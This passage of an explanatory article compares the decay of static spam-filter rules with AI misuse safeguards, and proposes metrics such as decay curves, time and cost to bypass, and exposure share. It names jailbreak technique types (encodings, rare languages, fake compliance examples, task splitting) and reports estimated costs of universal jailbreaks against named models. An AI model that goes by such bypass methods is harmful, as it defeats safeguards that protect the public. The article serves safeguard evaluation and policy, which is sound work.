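# How well static rules keep pace with adversaries who adapt to AI safeguards

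## What is a static rule, and what does it mean for an adversary to adapt to it?

A static rule is a safeguard that stays the same until someone formally revises it. Early e-mail filters are a simple example. A user could write a rule that discarded every message containing the word "Viagra", and senders responded by writing "V1agra". If the user added that spelling to the rule, senders could switch to "v.ia.g.ra", which people can still read easily but the revised rule doesn't catch.

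The first spam filters worked this way, as Brian Hayes recounted in American Scientist's *How Many Ways Can You Spell V1@gra?* (2007). People wrote the rules by hand, often with a Unix program called procmail, and a rule against the subject line "Free softwares!!" had no effect on "Cheap softwares!!". The disguises multiplied, and senders used more than 50 for the name "Viagra" in 2003, according to an antispam company's figures in Route Fifty's *50 ways to please your lover, and other spam tricks, continue* (2004). Hayes read about 10,000 of his own spam messages, found 113 spellings, and then searched three years of mail for each. "V1agra" turned up more than 400 times. Senders often used a spelling for a few months and then stopped using it for a while, although by Hayes's estimate they had a million or more readable spellings to choose from.

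The most common spelling he found was the plain one, and his own filter sent nearly all the messages to the junk folder, disguised or not. This doesn't fit well with the idea of a race between senders and filters. It seems many senders either did not bother to adapt or were adapting to someone else's filter.

Filter makers, meanwhile, began to treat the disguise itself as evidence of spam. By January 2006, SpamAssassin, a free filter that adds up points from many small rules, had rules that did this. In *Getting rid of "Via gra" & "c alis"*, forum user CharlieBrady (2006) showed that one message had scored 3.2 points for an attempt to disguise the word in the body and 1.8 for a version with gaps in the subject line. The message was the forum's automatic notice of a new post in a discussion about how to block such spam, so it was a false positive, a legitimate item that a detector wrongly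 flags.

Someone still had to write rules like these, whereas other filters learn to recognise spam. In the simplest version, the filter scores each word by dividing its frequency in spam by its frequency in all mail, and recomputes the scores as the user corrects its mistakes. After a few corrections, "V1agra" counts heavily against the next message that contains it, without anyone having written a rule. Such a filter is an adaptive defence, meaning a safeguard that its operators routinely change in response to new attacks, by retraining, new signatures or new settings. Attackers can still adapt to it. According to *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (2016), a review of the field, effective retraining led spammers to abandon one disguise and switch to newer ones, such as padding a message with innocuous words.

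### How AI safeguards work

AI developers face the same kind of adversary. A model that can explain chemistry to a student may also be able to help someone make a weapon, so developers add technical measures to stop users from getting harmful information or actions from the system. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* calls these measures misuse safeguards. Developers usually use several kinds together.

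Refusal training changes the model itself. Typically, people rate the model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answer they rated highly, including refusals of dangerous requests. A guardrail is a separate classifier, a program that sorts text into categories such as harmful and harmless, and it screens what goes into the model or comes out of it. Its internal settings don't change until someone retrains it, so between retrainings it is a static rule, even though nobody wrote the rule down in words.

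*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how safeguards might fit together at a hypothetical developer. An input classifier checks every request and rejects harmful ones. An output classifier then reads each remaining request together with its answer and can block the answer. A user who keeps making suspicious requests gets a temporary suspension, then a warning, then a ban, and identity checks make it hard to return under another name. The developer also pays people who report ways around the safeguards and adds their findings to the training data. It updates the assistant and its classifiers every 24 hours, so each component is fixed on any given day but the system adapts over a month.

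Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 of the bans. The bans cover all kinds of violations, including breaches of the company's rules on where it offers its service, so the total is not a count of people trying to defeat a safeguard.

A jailbreak is an input that defeats a safeguard and gets a model to give help its developer meant it to refuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on general-purpose AI, describes some well-known types. A user can put the request in Morse code or in a language that was scarce in the training data, precede it with invented examples of the model complying, or split a harmful task into harmless-looking steps and ask about each in a separate conversation. Many current models resist most of these, partly because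 developers use adversarial training, constructing attacks and training the model to handle them properly. But developers need specific examples of failure to train against, so they are continually updating models after someone has found a weakness, while attackers look for the next one.

Some jailbreaks work once, on one question, but a universal jailbreak works across many different harmful requests to the same model, which makes it far more useful to an attacker. Researchers define "universal" differently, so two teams could test the same attack and disagree about whether it qualifies. Clymer and colleagues require a procedure that turns any question into an input that gets the same response as unrestricted access would. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation FAR.AI, counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds more than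 75 percent of the time in at least one area of misuse, such as chemical weapons.

The study also shows how many variations are possible. Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, such as role-play framings, encodings and false claims of authority, mostly from public sources. Even with restrictions on which blocks could go together, there were more than 100 million combinations. The team reworked published prompts instead of copying them because they expected companies to have patched the exact wording of widely shared prompts. A reworded prompt keeps the same underlying mechanism, much as "Viagra" is still the same word when it is spelled differently.

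*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) notes that two systems may do equally well on plainly worded harmful requests but differ greatly in how easily someone can get round their safeguards, so a model's ordinary good behaviour is a poor guide to how it will fare under attack. It also points out that a developer can train a system to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, including harmless requests, and that such a system may score better under attack than it does without one.

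### Adaptation, drift, decay and displacement

A fixed safeguard can get worse even when no one is trying to beat it. In *"In vivo" spam filtering*, Tom Fawcett of Hewlett-Packard Laboratories gives two separate reasons why spam changes: new products and scams come into fashion, and spammers alter their messages to get past filters. In April 2003, for example, sellers flooded inboxes with offers of playing cards showing "Iraq's Most Wanted". A filter trained in March would have had little basis for treating those words as signs of spam, but the sellers had not designed the cards to fool a filter. The proportion of spam also changes. In one user's mail, the daily share ranged from 32 to 90 percent over a single month.

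Drift is any change over time in attacks or ordinary traffic, whether or not a safeguard caused it. Adaptation is drift that attackers cause by responding to a particular safeguard. The playing cards are an example of drift without adaptation, and "v.ia.g.ra" is an example of adaptation.

Drift and adaptation both lead to decay, the loss of a fixed safeguard's performance over time. Somebody who watches a frozen filter miss more spam each month cannot tell from the rising numbers alone whether drift or adaptation is the cause. The difference matters for the remedy. A scheduled refresh deals reasonably well with drift but less well with adaptation, since attackers can respond to the refreshed version too.

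Attackers can also switch to a target or channel that the safeguard does not cover, which is called displacement. In AI, the obvious channel is another company's model. When Timm and colleagues tested four leading models in July 2026, random search found a universal jailbreak for about $58 on xAI's Grok 4.5 and about $278 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither random search nor a further search guided by experts found one on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A person refused by one model could therefore try another, though the study estimated only what this would cost and did not observe attackers doing it. The gap between models still shows why a safeguard's own records can mislead. If attackers have switched to another model, the safeguard's miss rate may look excellent while the harm continues.

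### The safeguard and the law that requires it

A clause in a statute is also a static rule, since its wording doesn't change until a legislature or an agency amends it. A technical safeguard and the law that requires it can both be static, and one can change without the other.

A law can require safeguards to change even when its own wording stays the same. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 regulation on products with digital elements, requires manufacturers to "address and remediate vulnerabilities without delay", including through security updates, as reproduced in Danish Standards' *essential cybersecurity requirements and definitions* (2025). According to Hannes Snellman's *Obligations of Economic Operators*, manufacturers must also have procedures for handling weaknesses reported by insiders or outsiders. This wording doesn't have to be amended when a new attack appears,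 because the duty to repair still applies even though each repair is different. Article 14 of the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) similarly requires an AI provider that discovers illegal content to stop it and correct the problem with measures such as further training of the model.

A law can also freeze a safeguard. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a rule requiring developers to fine-tune their models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training on people's ratings described above. Developers would have to keep using that technique even after a better one appeared. The safeguard would be only partly frozen, because they could still collect new ratings. If a statute instead contained a list of forbidden words, developers could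 not update the list.

Real documents can fall in between. The National Technical Committee 260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024), which supports the Chinese measures, specifies a keyword library, the device early spam filters used, and says it should hold at least 10,000 entries. But the committee evidently did not expect a fixed list to last, because the document also requires timely updates to the library and recommends them at least once a week. It recommends monthly updates for the questions that test the model.

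### Four forms of legal requirement

Lawyers and regulators have many overlapping names for the ways a law can impose a safety duty. The US National Academies chapter *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* classifies these ways by whether the law requires a means or an end, and whether it addresses one cause of a problem or the whole problem. Three of the forms that matter for AI safeguards come from this scheme.

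A prescriptive requirement is a legal duty to use a named measure, such as a rule that a plant must install a particular type of valve. An inspector can check compliance by looking for the valve.

A performance-based standard is a legal duty to reach a measured result by any means. A building code may require that everyone can get out within a set time and let the architect decide on the stairs and doors. How well the standard works then depends on how the result is measured. For AI, the equivalent might be a ceiling on the share of jailbreak attempts that succeed in a specified test.

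A management-based requirement legally obliges a firm to run a process of assessing, testing and correcting risks. Coglianese and Lazer named this form in *Management-Based Regulation*, and described it as a duty on firms to do their own planning and internal rule-making, where the law specifies neither the technology nor the output. For example, a food factory may have to work out where contamination could enter its production line, set controls at those points and keep checking them. A requirement that a manufacturer have procedures for repairing reported weaknesses is also broadly of this kind. Some regulatory professionals loosely call these duties "performance-based" as well.

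The fourth form is the continuously updated standard, a list, test or specification that the law makes binding and that a designated body may revise without new legislation. Suppose a law requires electricians to follow the latest edition of a wiring code. When the code's committee publishes a new edition, the electricians' duty changes without any action by the legislature. Whether a rule updates this way depends on how it cites the standard. The Chinese technical document explains that a dated reference fixes one edition, while an undated reference follows the newest, including any amendments. The standard that the document itself lists, a 2022 glossary of security terms, is cited with a date, so that reference stays fixed to the 2022 edition.

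A continuously updated standard, in the legal sense, needs legal force as well as regular revision. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0, sets out common jailbreaks that a model should withstand, and FAR.AI plans to revise it as attackers and defenders develop new tools. But the standard is voluntary, so a legislature would have to give it force before it qualified. The legislature would then have to decide how much authority to give the people who revise it.

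A rule can also combine these forms, for example by requiring protective equipment (a named measure) that has passed a fire test (a measured result). Choosing among the forms for AI depends on how fast fixed safeguards fail compared with ones that someone keeps updating, and on which legal form can keep up with that pace.

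## How can the race between rules and adversaries be measured?

The most direct way to measure how fast a fixed safeguard fails is to keep testing it on newer attacks. Researchers train a detector on data up to some date, then score it on data from each later month without updating it. The monthly scores, plotted over time, form its decay curve.

Malware researchers have worked out this method in the most detail. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and Jordaney, 2018) set out rules for such tests on Android apps, and Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) extended the work under the same title. The first rule is that every training sample must be older than every test sample. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, so a detector that has seen one member of a family can often recognise the others. If researchers mix the dates at random, the detector can train on families that did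 not exist when some of the test apps were released. The well-known Android detector Drebin scored 0.85 when Kan and colleagues mixed the dates and 0.47 when they tested it only on later apps.

The second rule is that the malicious and harmless apps must come from the same period. Otherwise the detector may just learn to tell old apps from new ones, for example by which version of Android's functions they use. The third is that the share of malware in the test must match the share users encounter, which Kan and colleagues put at roughly 10 percent for Android.

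The share of malware among the apps tested affects the F1 score, the measure researchers usually use. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged items that are malicious, with recall, the share of attacks that the detector catches. A detector that catches 80 percent of attacks and wrongly flags 2 percent of legitimate apps has an F1 score of 0.81 on 1,000 apps if 100 are malicious, and 0.89 if 900 are. So a decay curve based on F1 scores can move just because the share of malware has changed. A curve of the false negative rate, with the false positive rate held constant, doesn't have this problem.

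### The area under time

To compare whole curves, Pendlebury and colleagues reduced each one to a single number, the area under time, or AUT:

AUT = [1/(N − 1)] × the sum, for k = 1 to N − 1, of [f(k) + f(k + 1)]/2

Here f(k) is the detector's performance in period k, and N is the number of periods. The formula averages each neighbouring pair of scores and then averages the results. Suppose a frozen detector scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 in four successive months. The pairs average 0.85, 0.70 and 0.55, and the average of those three is an AUT of 0.70. A perfect detector would score 1.

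A detector that scored 0.7 every month would also have an AUT of 0.70, as would one that improved from 0.5 to 0.9 by the same steps in reverse. Anyone deciding how often to update a safeguard therefore needs the monthly scores as well as the AUT. Kan and colleagues found two detectors with almost the same AUT over four years, although one did better in the second year, and they suggest also computing AUT over shorter windows.

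The result also depends on the starting date, which *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025) calls "Temporal Luck". The paper proposes repeating the test from several starting dates and averaging the AUTs. In one of its comparisons, two detectors averaged 0.72 and 0.70, with standard deviations of 0.06 and 0.10 across starting dates. A test from a single starting date could therefore have ranked them in the opposite order.

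### Comparing a frozen copy with an updated one

A decay curve shows how much performance a fixed safeguard loses, but not how much of that loss updates would have prevented. To find out, researchers can run two copies of a detector on the same later data, leaving one unchanged and retraining the other at intervals. The difference in their performance in each period is an estimate of how much updating helps.

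*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) applies this design to ten months of jailbreaks, with an updated detector that learns from all the data collected so far. In one version, the detector's own predictions serve as labels for its next round of training, so people don't have to label the data. The paper compares how many jailbreaks each detector catches at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. Without such a limit, an updated detector could catch more attacks just by flagging more inputs of every kind.

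The updated copy should also be trained only on information that defenders could have had at the time. Pendlebury and colleagues cite evidence that antivirus verdicts on an app take about a year to settle. An experiment that retrains the copy every month on settled verdicts uses information that no real defender would have had yet, which exaggerates the benefit of updating.

A harder problem is that recorded attacks can't adapt to the detector being tested. The attackers were trying to beat whatever defence was in use at the time, if any, and would have behaved differently towards the updated copy. Replaying old attacks can show that updates help against them, but it can't show what attackers would have tried next. It may also overstate how well the frozen copy performs, since nobody in the data was trying to beat that detector.

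### Time to bypass

Decay curves need many attacks and months of data, which a new AI guardrail doesn't have. Evaluators can instead pay skilled people to attack it and record how long they take. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the institute's experts needed 10 minutes to develop a universal jailbreak for one system and more than seven hours for another released six months later. In *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's Xander Davies calls attack time "a pretty rough metric".

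The time testers take to break a safeguard depends on what counts as success. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), testers had to find a single strategy that worked on eight harmful questions, and an answer counted if it earned at least half the marks that a model without safeguards would get. A stricter pass mark would have meant longer times. Clymer and colleagues propose drawing a curve for each tester instead, with the time spent on one axis and the number of harmful requests fulfilled on the other. The developer can then read off how long an attacker would need to get one answer, or fifty. Whenever the developer would have banned a tester, it lets them continue but adds to their time, based on a separate test of how long people take to get round the identity checks.

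Some testers never succeed, and leaving them out makes the average time to success misleadingly short. Suppose ten people each get up to 40 hours, and four of them succeed, after 5, 10, 20 and 35 hours. Those four took 17.5 hours on average, but the other six never succeeded, so the median for the whole group is more than 40 hours. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with waiting times, accounts for such unfinished attempts. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) applies it to jailbreaks, counting strategies tried instead of hours. It estimates the probability of having found a jailbreak after each number of strategies, and uses the area under the resulting curve as a summary. If two models fail equally often in the end, the one that fails sooner has the larger area.

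Even the hours spent on testing may be estimates. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the researchers estimated the hours for a public testing programme by dividing time into short intervals and counting a tester as active in any interval with at least one query. They chose the interval length so that the total came close to the hours reported by 69 participants in a survey. They warn that people may have overstated their hours, which would inflate the estimate for the whole programme.

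Expert working hours don't convert directly into calendar days either. Suppose a bypass takes 200 hours of searching, and that different people's hours add up. One tester working eight hours a day would need 25 working days, but 100 people each working two hours a day would need one. Real attackers may be less skilled than the testers, and AISI expects a novice to take far longer than its experts did. But there may be many more attackers than testers, and only one has to succeed and publish the method.

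### Cost to bypass

Money is an alternative unit of measurement when a program does most of the searching. Timm and colleagues calculated their dollar estimates by multiplying the price of one attempt by the number of candidate jailbreaks an attacker tries before one works and the number of attempts spent on each candidate. Their imagined attacker tries each candidate on eight harmful requests and drops it if it works on fewer than half. The attacker then tests the remaining candidates on about a hundred requests and stops at the first that passes the 75 percent mark.

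The method also accounts for near-duplicates. If ten successful jailbreaks are variations on one trick, the model has fewer than ten separate weaknesses, so the estimated cost goes up.

The dollar figures depend a lot on how the attacker searches. For chemical weapons, the estimate for Grok 4.5 is $102 with the quick first test and $719 without it. The ranking of the models hardly changes with the search method, so the estimates are more useful for comparing models than as actual prices. They also assume that the attacker already has the team's software.

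Where the search found no universal jailbreak, Timm and colleagues give a lower bound on the cost of finding one. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, they are 95 percent confident that an attacker using the same method would have to spend at least $14,200 in each area of misuse. The bound does not cover attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which the team excluded. The automated grader also missed 58 (24 percent) of the 246 responses that human reviewers judged to be jailbroken, which makes models look somewhat more secure than they are.

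### Repair time

Repair time runs from the first successful bypass to a working fix in use, and both ends can be hard to date. In a parallel from software security, *Aftershock* (2026) follows fixes from the Linux kernel, the core of the Android operating system, into the versions of Android that use it. It finds a period of exposure for 397 combinations of a flaw and an Android version if measurement starts when kernel developers publish a fix, but for only 188 if it starts when the flaw gets its entry in a public catalogue.

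Maintainers had patched 106 of those 188, after a median of 20.9 days. The other 82 were still open after a median of 86.4 days. Averaging only the completed repairs would leave out many of the slowest ones, just as dropping unsuccessful testers distorts the time to bypass. A patch also has to reach people's phones. *Aftershock* gives the time until users received a patch in eight cases. It was more than 60 days in all eight and more than 180 in four.

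An outsider may be unable to tell whether a repair to an AI system's safeguards is complete. AISI found a universal jailbreak that got OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to comply with malicious cyber requests, and OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version, so the repair has no confirmed end date.

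### The exposure share

Time to bypass and repair time together determine how much of the time a safeguard is open to a known bypass. Suppose that after each fix it takes a days on average until a new bypass appears, and that the developer then needs r days on average to repair it. A full cycle lasts a + r days on average, and the bypass works for r of them. Over n cycles, it works for about n × r days out of n × (a + r). The n cancels, which leaves the long-run exposure share:

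exposure share = r/(a + r)

If a new bypass appears 30 days after each fix, the results are as follows.

| Mean repair time | Mean length of a cycle | Exposure share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 31 days | 3.2% |
| 14 days | 44 days | 31.8% |
| 3 years (1,095 days) | 1,125 days | 97.3% |

These numbers are hypothetical. The three-year case could represent a safeguard that a developer can't legally change until a legislature amends the law. Open-weight models, which users can download and run themselves, are a more extreme case. AISI points out that developers can't patch jailbreaks in them, so r has no limit and the share approaches 100 percent.

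The share depends only on the ratio of r to a. Halving the repair time from 14 days to 7 lowers the share from 31.8 to 18.9 percent, and so does doubling the time until the next bypass from 30 days to 60. A developer can therefore make up for a weak safeguard with fast repairs, at least in this simple model.

The count for r starts at the first successful bypass, even if the developer is unaware of it. If a bypass goes unnoticed for 20 days and the developer fixes it one day after hearing of it, r is 21 days and the exposure share is 41.2 percent. Counting from the report would give an r of one day and an exposure share of 3.2 percent.

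In other respects the formula makes things look worse than they are. Many attackers won't know about a bypass that works. Some bypasses give an attacker a few useful answers but not a whole plan. Other layers of defence, such as account bans, may stop someone who has got past the guardrail. But the formula assumes that there is only one bypass at a time and that a and r stay constant, so it will be too optimistic if attackers get faster.

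How long safeguards can acceptably stay broken depends on what an attacker can do in that time. Clymer and colleagues simulated a deployment in which a universal jailbreak suddenly appears and the safeguards stop working entirely. With their example settings, the risk took three months to exceed the developer's limit, because a novice would need a long time to turn the model's help into a weapon. Responding within a month would then be fast enough, but they add that a month would be too slow if a jailbreak allowed someone to do large-scale harm within days.

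### Attacks missing from the data

All of these measures are less accurate when attacks go unnoticed. Suppose a filter faces 1,000 attacks, stops 800 and misses 200, and its operators later discover 50 of the misses. They will record 850 attacks and calculate a false negative rate of 5.9 percent, when the true rate is 20 percent. If attackers become better at hiding, the recorded rate may even improve.

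Research datasets have the same weakness. Kan and colleagues treated an app as malware if at least four antivirus programs flagged it and as harmless if none did, and left out the apps in between. This is a reasonable way to label hundreds of thousands of apps, but malware that no antivirus program recognises is labelled harmless. If an experimental detector catches it, the test records a false positive.

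### Telling adaptation from drift

*TIF* (2025), a study of Android malware detectors, calls the causes of drift "largely unobservable". It splits its data by date, which measures the loss of performance but doesn't separate possible causes, such as new malware families or changes in Android. The study also leaves out attackers who deliberately alter their programs to beat a known detector. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) said that research on drift ignored whether an adversary was behind the change.

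Researchers need, at a minimum, dated data. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that a single snapshot can't show drift, however it is divided. Dated samples let researchers measure drift without relying on any one detector. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) does this by checking which app features are associated with malware in the training data and whether they still are in the next month or quarter. If many of these associations have disappeared or reversed, the data have drifted, though the cause could be either changing fashions in app development or evasion.

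To isolate adaptation, researchers need a change to the safeguard with a known date. Suppose a spam filter gets a new rule against a disguised spelling. If senders are responding to the rule, the spelling should soon become rarer, while disguises the rule doesn't cover should stay as common or spread. Researchers have to count the spelling in all incoming mail, including blocked mail, or the rule will make the spelling seem to disappear.

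A comparison group makes the test stronger. Suppose the spelling falls from 20 to 8 percent of spam sent to users of the filter, and from 20 to 17 percent of spam sent to users of a different filter. The 3-point fall in the second group is a rough estimate of what would have happened without the rule, so the rule may have caused the other 9 points of the fall in the first group. If senders send everyone the same messages, though, their response to the rule will appear in both groups and the comparison will understate the rule's effect.

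A rule can also appear to have driven a trick away when it didn't, because people tend to write rules when a trick is most common, and many tricks fade on their own, as Hayes's spellings did. Several rules with different release dates give more convincing evidence than one, especially if each decline follows its own rule. The release date still only approximates when a rule starts to have an effect, since users may install an update weeks later and spammers may read a public rule before its release.

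A defender who controls the system could run a cleaner experiment by training two detectors that perform equally well and deploying only one. Both face the same drift, but attackers can probe only the deployed one. If its catch rate falls from 95 to 80 percent while the other's falls from 95 to 90, drift accounts for about 5 points of the loss and adaptation for about 10. The detectors would have to differ enough that an attack designed to beat one doesn't automatically beat the other. Otherwise, some of the adaptation would look like drift.

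## How long did fixed spam rules keep working?

SpamAssassin provides much of the dated record needed to test old spam rules on newer spam. Its developers publish every rule, and old releases are still available, so researchers can run a filter from 2002 on spam from 2010 and see how much it recognises.

Most of SpamAssassin's rules are patterns that the program compares with a message's text or its header, the block of technical details about who sent the message and how it travelled. One pattern matches "Vagira", "Vigara", "Viaggra" and "Viaegra", and no other spelling. Each rule has a published default score, which users can change. The program adds up the scores of the matching rules and treats the message as spam if the total reaches a threshold, usually 5.0. The forum notice described earlier reached the threshold on its two disguise rules alone. Most spam matches more than two rules,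 so a message that avoids one of them may still end up in the junk folder.

### Six releases and twelve years of spam

Guerra, Guedes and colleagues, in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (2010), ran six SpamAssassin releases on 2,223,353 spam messages from 1998 to 2010. The messages came from Bruce Guenter's Spam Archive, which he collects using spam traps, email addresses that exist only to receive spam. The team turned off every rule that depends on an outside blacklist because old copies weren't always available.

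The rule sets changed a lot from one release to the next:

| Release | Date | Rules | Added | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4.3 | October 2002 | 655 | – | – |
| 2.6.4 | July 2003 | 591 | 283 | 347 |
| 3.0.0 | June 2004 | 463 | 187 | 315 |
| 3.1.0 | June 2005 | 500 | 159 | 122 |
| 3.2.0 | January 2007 | 636 | 367 | 231 |
| 3.3.0 | June 2009 | 475 | 92 | 253 |

Each time, the developers removed between 26 and 53 percent of the existing rules because they no longer considered them useful. However, a rule can stop being useful even if no spammer has reacted to it.

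Guerra and colleagues counted how many of the rules new in each release matched an average spam message from each year. The count peaked around the release year and then fell for every release except the last, which came out only months before the data ended. They also checked which release had the most rules matching each message. Release 3.2.0 was the best match for more than 65 percent of the spam from 2006, but less than 30 percent of the spam from 2007, the year it came out. They concluded that spammers start to drop tactics as soon as a new release detects them.

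Drift in spam over time explains the timing at least as well as spammers reacting to the rules. Developers write rules by looking at the spam they already have, so the spam of 2006 was in effect the training data for release 3.2.0. Every release after the first did best on spam from the year before it came out, before spammers could react to the finished release. Drift alone would cause some decline after that peak.

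"Best match" is also a relative measure, so release 3.2.0 could have lost first place in 2007 even if it matched as many rules as before. For many of that year's messages, it was replaced as the best match by release 3.3.0, whose developers had two more years of spam to learn from.

The archive's sources also changed. Wang, Irani and Pu (2014), in *Is Email Business Dying?*, report that one of Guenter's traps accepted mail for any name at its domain and received more and more spam, most of it duplicates, until he disabled it after 2006. Closing this trap may therefore explain part of the change between 2006 and 2007. Nobody has published how well 3.2.0 matched that trap's spam, so the size of this effect is unknown.

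The most serious problem is that a count of matched rules isn't a count of missed spam. A message that used to match nine rules and now matches six may still score well over 5.0. Guerra and colleagues do have one analysis that uses the threshold. They recorded which of the six releases would have caught each message, and a clustering program sorted the messages into four groups:

| Share of all spam | Which releases caught it |
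|---|---|
| 41% | The 2002 release caught 57%, and the later ones 79% to 98% |
| 36% | The first three caught 7% or less, 3.1.0 caught 22%, and the last two at least 99% |
| 12% | Only 3.3.0 caught it reliably |
| 11% | None caught more than 33% |

By the end of the period, the first group made up about 20 percent of current spam and the second almost 50 percent. Release 3.2.0 caught nearly everything in both, so three years after its release it would still have caught roughly 70 percent of the archive's current spam, using content and header rules alone. The same arithmetic gives about 20 percent for the 2002 release, by then more than seven years old. These estimates are rough because the catch rates are averages over all years. The false positive rates are unknown because the team tested no legitimate mail. Still, the decline looks much slower than the drop from 65 to 30 percent suggests.

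The decay of the rules is clearest in the third group. It accounted for less than 10 percent of spam each year until 2007, when it started to grow, and release 3.2.0 caught practically none of it. These figures don't show whether its senders designed it to beat SpamAssassin.

### Tricks that died out and tricks that stayed

Calton Pu and Steve Webb proposed in 2006 that spam techniques follow one of two main patterns. In extinction, spammers eventually abandon a technique, while in co-existence they keep using it even though filters detect it.

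Guerra and colleagues compared how common each spam technique was before and after the release of a rule that detected it. Most techniques became rarer, but many became more common. Fake message identifiers in the format of Microsoft's Outlook fell from 23 percent of spam to 1 percent, and subject lines in capitals fell from 13 percent to 1 percent. But illegal characters in the subject line rose from 1 to 5 percent, and messages from computers whose declared name was a string of four numbers, like an internet address, rose from 2 to 9 percent.

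The new releases may not have caused all of these falls. Pu and Webb had noticed that spammers increasingly used web-page code to disguise words in 2003, and that the practice slowly declined from the end of that year, which they attributed to filters. Guerra and colleagues found that SpamAssassin's rules against it first appeared in release 3.0.0, in 2004, and took this as support for that explanation. But by those dates, the decline began before the release. The new rules may have sped up the decline, or other filters may have started it.

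Spam also comes in short campaigns. Microsoft's *How long does a spam run last, anyways?* (2006) tracked one with the subject line "Dan Rather must be fired!", which ran for nine days in September 2004, and reported that many others lasted about a week. A rule that matches the wording of such a campaign will soon stop catching anything, whether or not the spammers know about the rule.

Irwin and Friedman, in *Spam Construction Trends*, repeated Pu and Webb's study using 169,274 messages, most from 2003 to 2007. They classified 51 percent of the rules as extinct, 31 percent as co-existent, and 18 percent as complex, meaning that the rule's matches fluctuated too much to fit either pattern. Pu and Webb's figures were 48, 13 and 39 percent. Both studies classified about half the rules as extinct, but Irwin and Friedman had to invent their own criteria because Pu and Webb hadn't published their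 exact ones.

Those criteria make it easy for a rule to count as extinct. A rule with no matches in the last month of data could not count as co-existent, and with an average of only 3,385 messages a month, a rare technique could be absent by chance. The extinct group also included rules that had hardly ever matched. The rules came from SpamAssassin 3.2.3, and by Guerra and colleagues' count, more than half of those in the 3.2 series were new in 2007, so a technique that faded in 2005 can't have faded in response to one of those new rules. However, the developers had already deleted many older rules that no longer worked, which makes the remaining rules look more durable than rules in general.

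The best evidence that spammers do react comes from Hotmail, Microsoft's e-mail service, whose staff could see the incoming spam and knew when they had changed the filter. Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman (2007) describe a trick that replaced ordinary letters with their numeric codes, which a mail program displays as normal text. In 2003 it appeared in 5 percent of spam sent to Hotmail. Spammers dropped it shortly after Hotmail and others began to detect it, and by 2004 its share was zero. A second trick, splitting words with invisible comments, rose from 7 to 15 percent over the same period. It has many variants and is harder to detect. Some new filtering techniques worked well on years of stored mail, but spammers adapted to them within a week of deployment.

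Hotmail was an unusually attractive target because anyone could open an account there, send test messages to it and keep changing them until one got through. Spammers seem to have treated AOL, another large provider, the same way. According to SpamAssassin's *Wouldn't a secret ruleset work better?*, the developers noticed random text appearing in spam and assumed it was meant to beat an open-source filter that recognises copies of known spam. The documentation of a spammers' program later showed that its makers had added the text to beat a similar system at AOL, even though AOL had kept that system secret.

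Spammers' reactions to other filters complicate any test that uses SpamAssassin's release dates. ASRG's *Update from the Analysis & Characterization Group* (2003), a report to a mailing list for anti-spam research, says that a group of researchers compared large, independently collected samples of spam and found that nearly everyone got the same messages. If so, a trick that spammers drop because of Hotmail or AOL will disappear from everybody's mail, and whichever SpamAssassin release came out around that time will seem to have caused the change.

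### Rules that went on matching

In the same update, Terry Sullivan challenged the belief that spammers change their tactics quickly. The group had analysed about 2,500 spam messages spanning two and a half years. Sullivan wrote that spam does change, but "*very* slowly", with long stable periods and occasional jumps.

Sullivan's method, as Guerra and colleagues describe it, started from the SpamAssassin rules that each message matched. It then used principal component analysis, a statistical technique, to condense the hundreds of rules into two combined measures, which kept 86 percent of the variation between messages. The measure that held 70 percent of the variation stayed constant over time, while the other, which held 16 percent, changed. Most of the differences between spam messages therefore had little to do with when they were sent.

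The sample was small, however, and seems to have come from one person. Juntunen (2004) wrote that he had saved all his spam since late 2000 and run it through SpamAssassin 2.6.1 before Sullivan analysed it, though he put the total at about 12,000 messages. The method also misses new tricks that no rule covers, so a fixed set of rules will make spam look more stable than it is.

*The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule*, by the SpamAssassin developer Justin Mason, follows a single rule called MIME_BOUND_DD_DIGITS. The rule matches a particular form of MIME boundary, the string of characters that separates the parts of an e-mail, such as the text and an attachment. Recipients don't see the boundary. The pattern occurred in 17.5 percent of the project's spam from January 2004 to May 2005 and in none of its legitimate mail.

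A contributor proposed the rule on 15 May 2004, and it was in the project's public code the next day. Its matches stayed about level for four months, though they should have fallen from late May if spammers had been watching the code. After the rule came out in release 3.0.0, which Mason dates to mid-September, matches declined a little, and then very slowly. In May 2005, a year after publication, the rule still matched "a good portion of spam".

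Mason chose this rule because its success showed that some rules can keep working after publication, so it is weak evidence of how long a typical rule lasts. A more extreme example is a SpamAssassin rule that matched the phrase "My Wife, Jody" from a chain letter already circulating in the 1990s, and kept catching new copies for many years. Mason suspected that many spammers relied on pirated software they couldn't update, and that they cared less about SpamAssassin than about AOL.

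### Filters that learn from corrections

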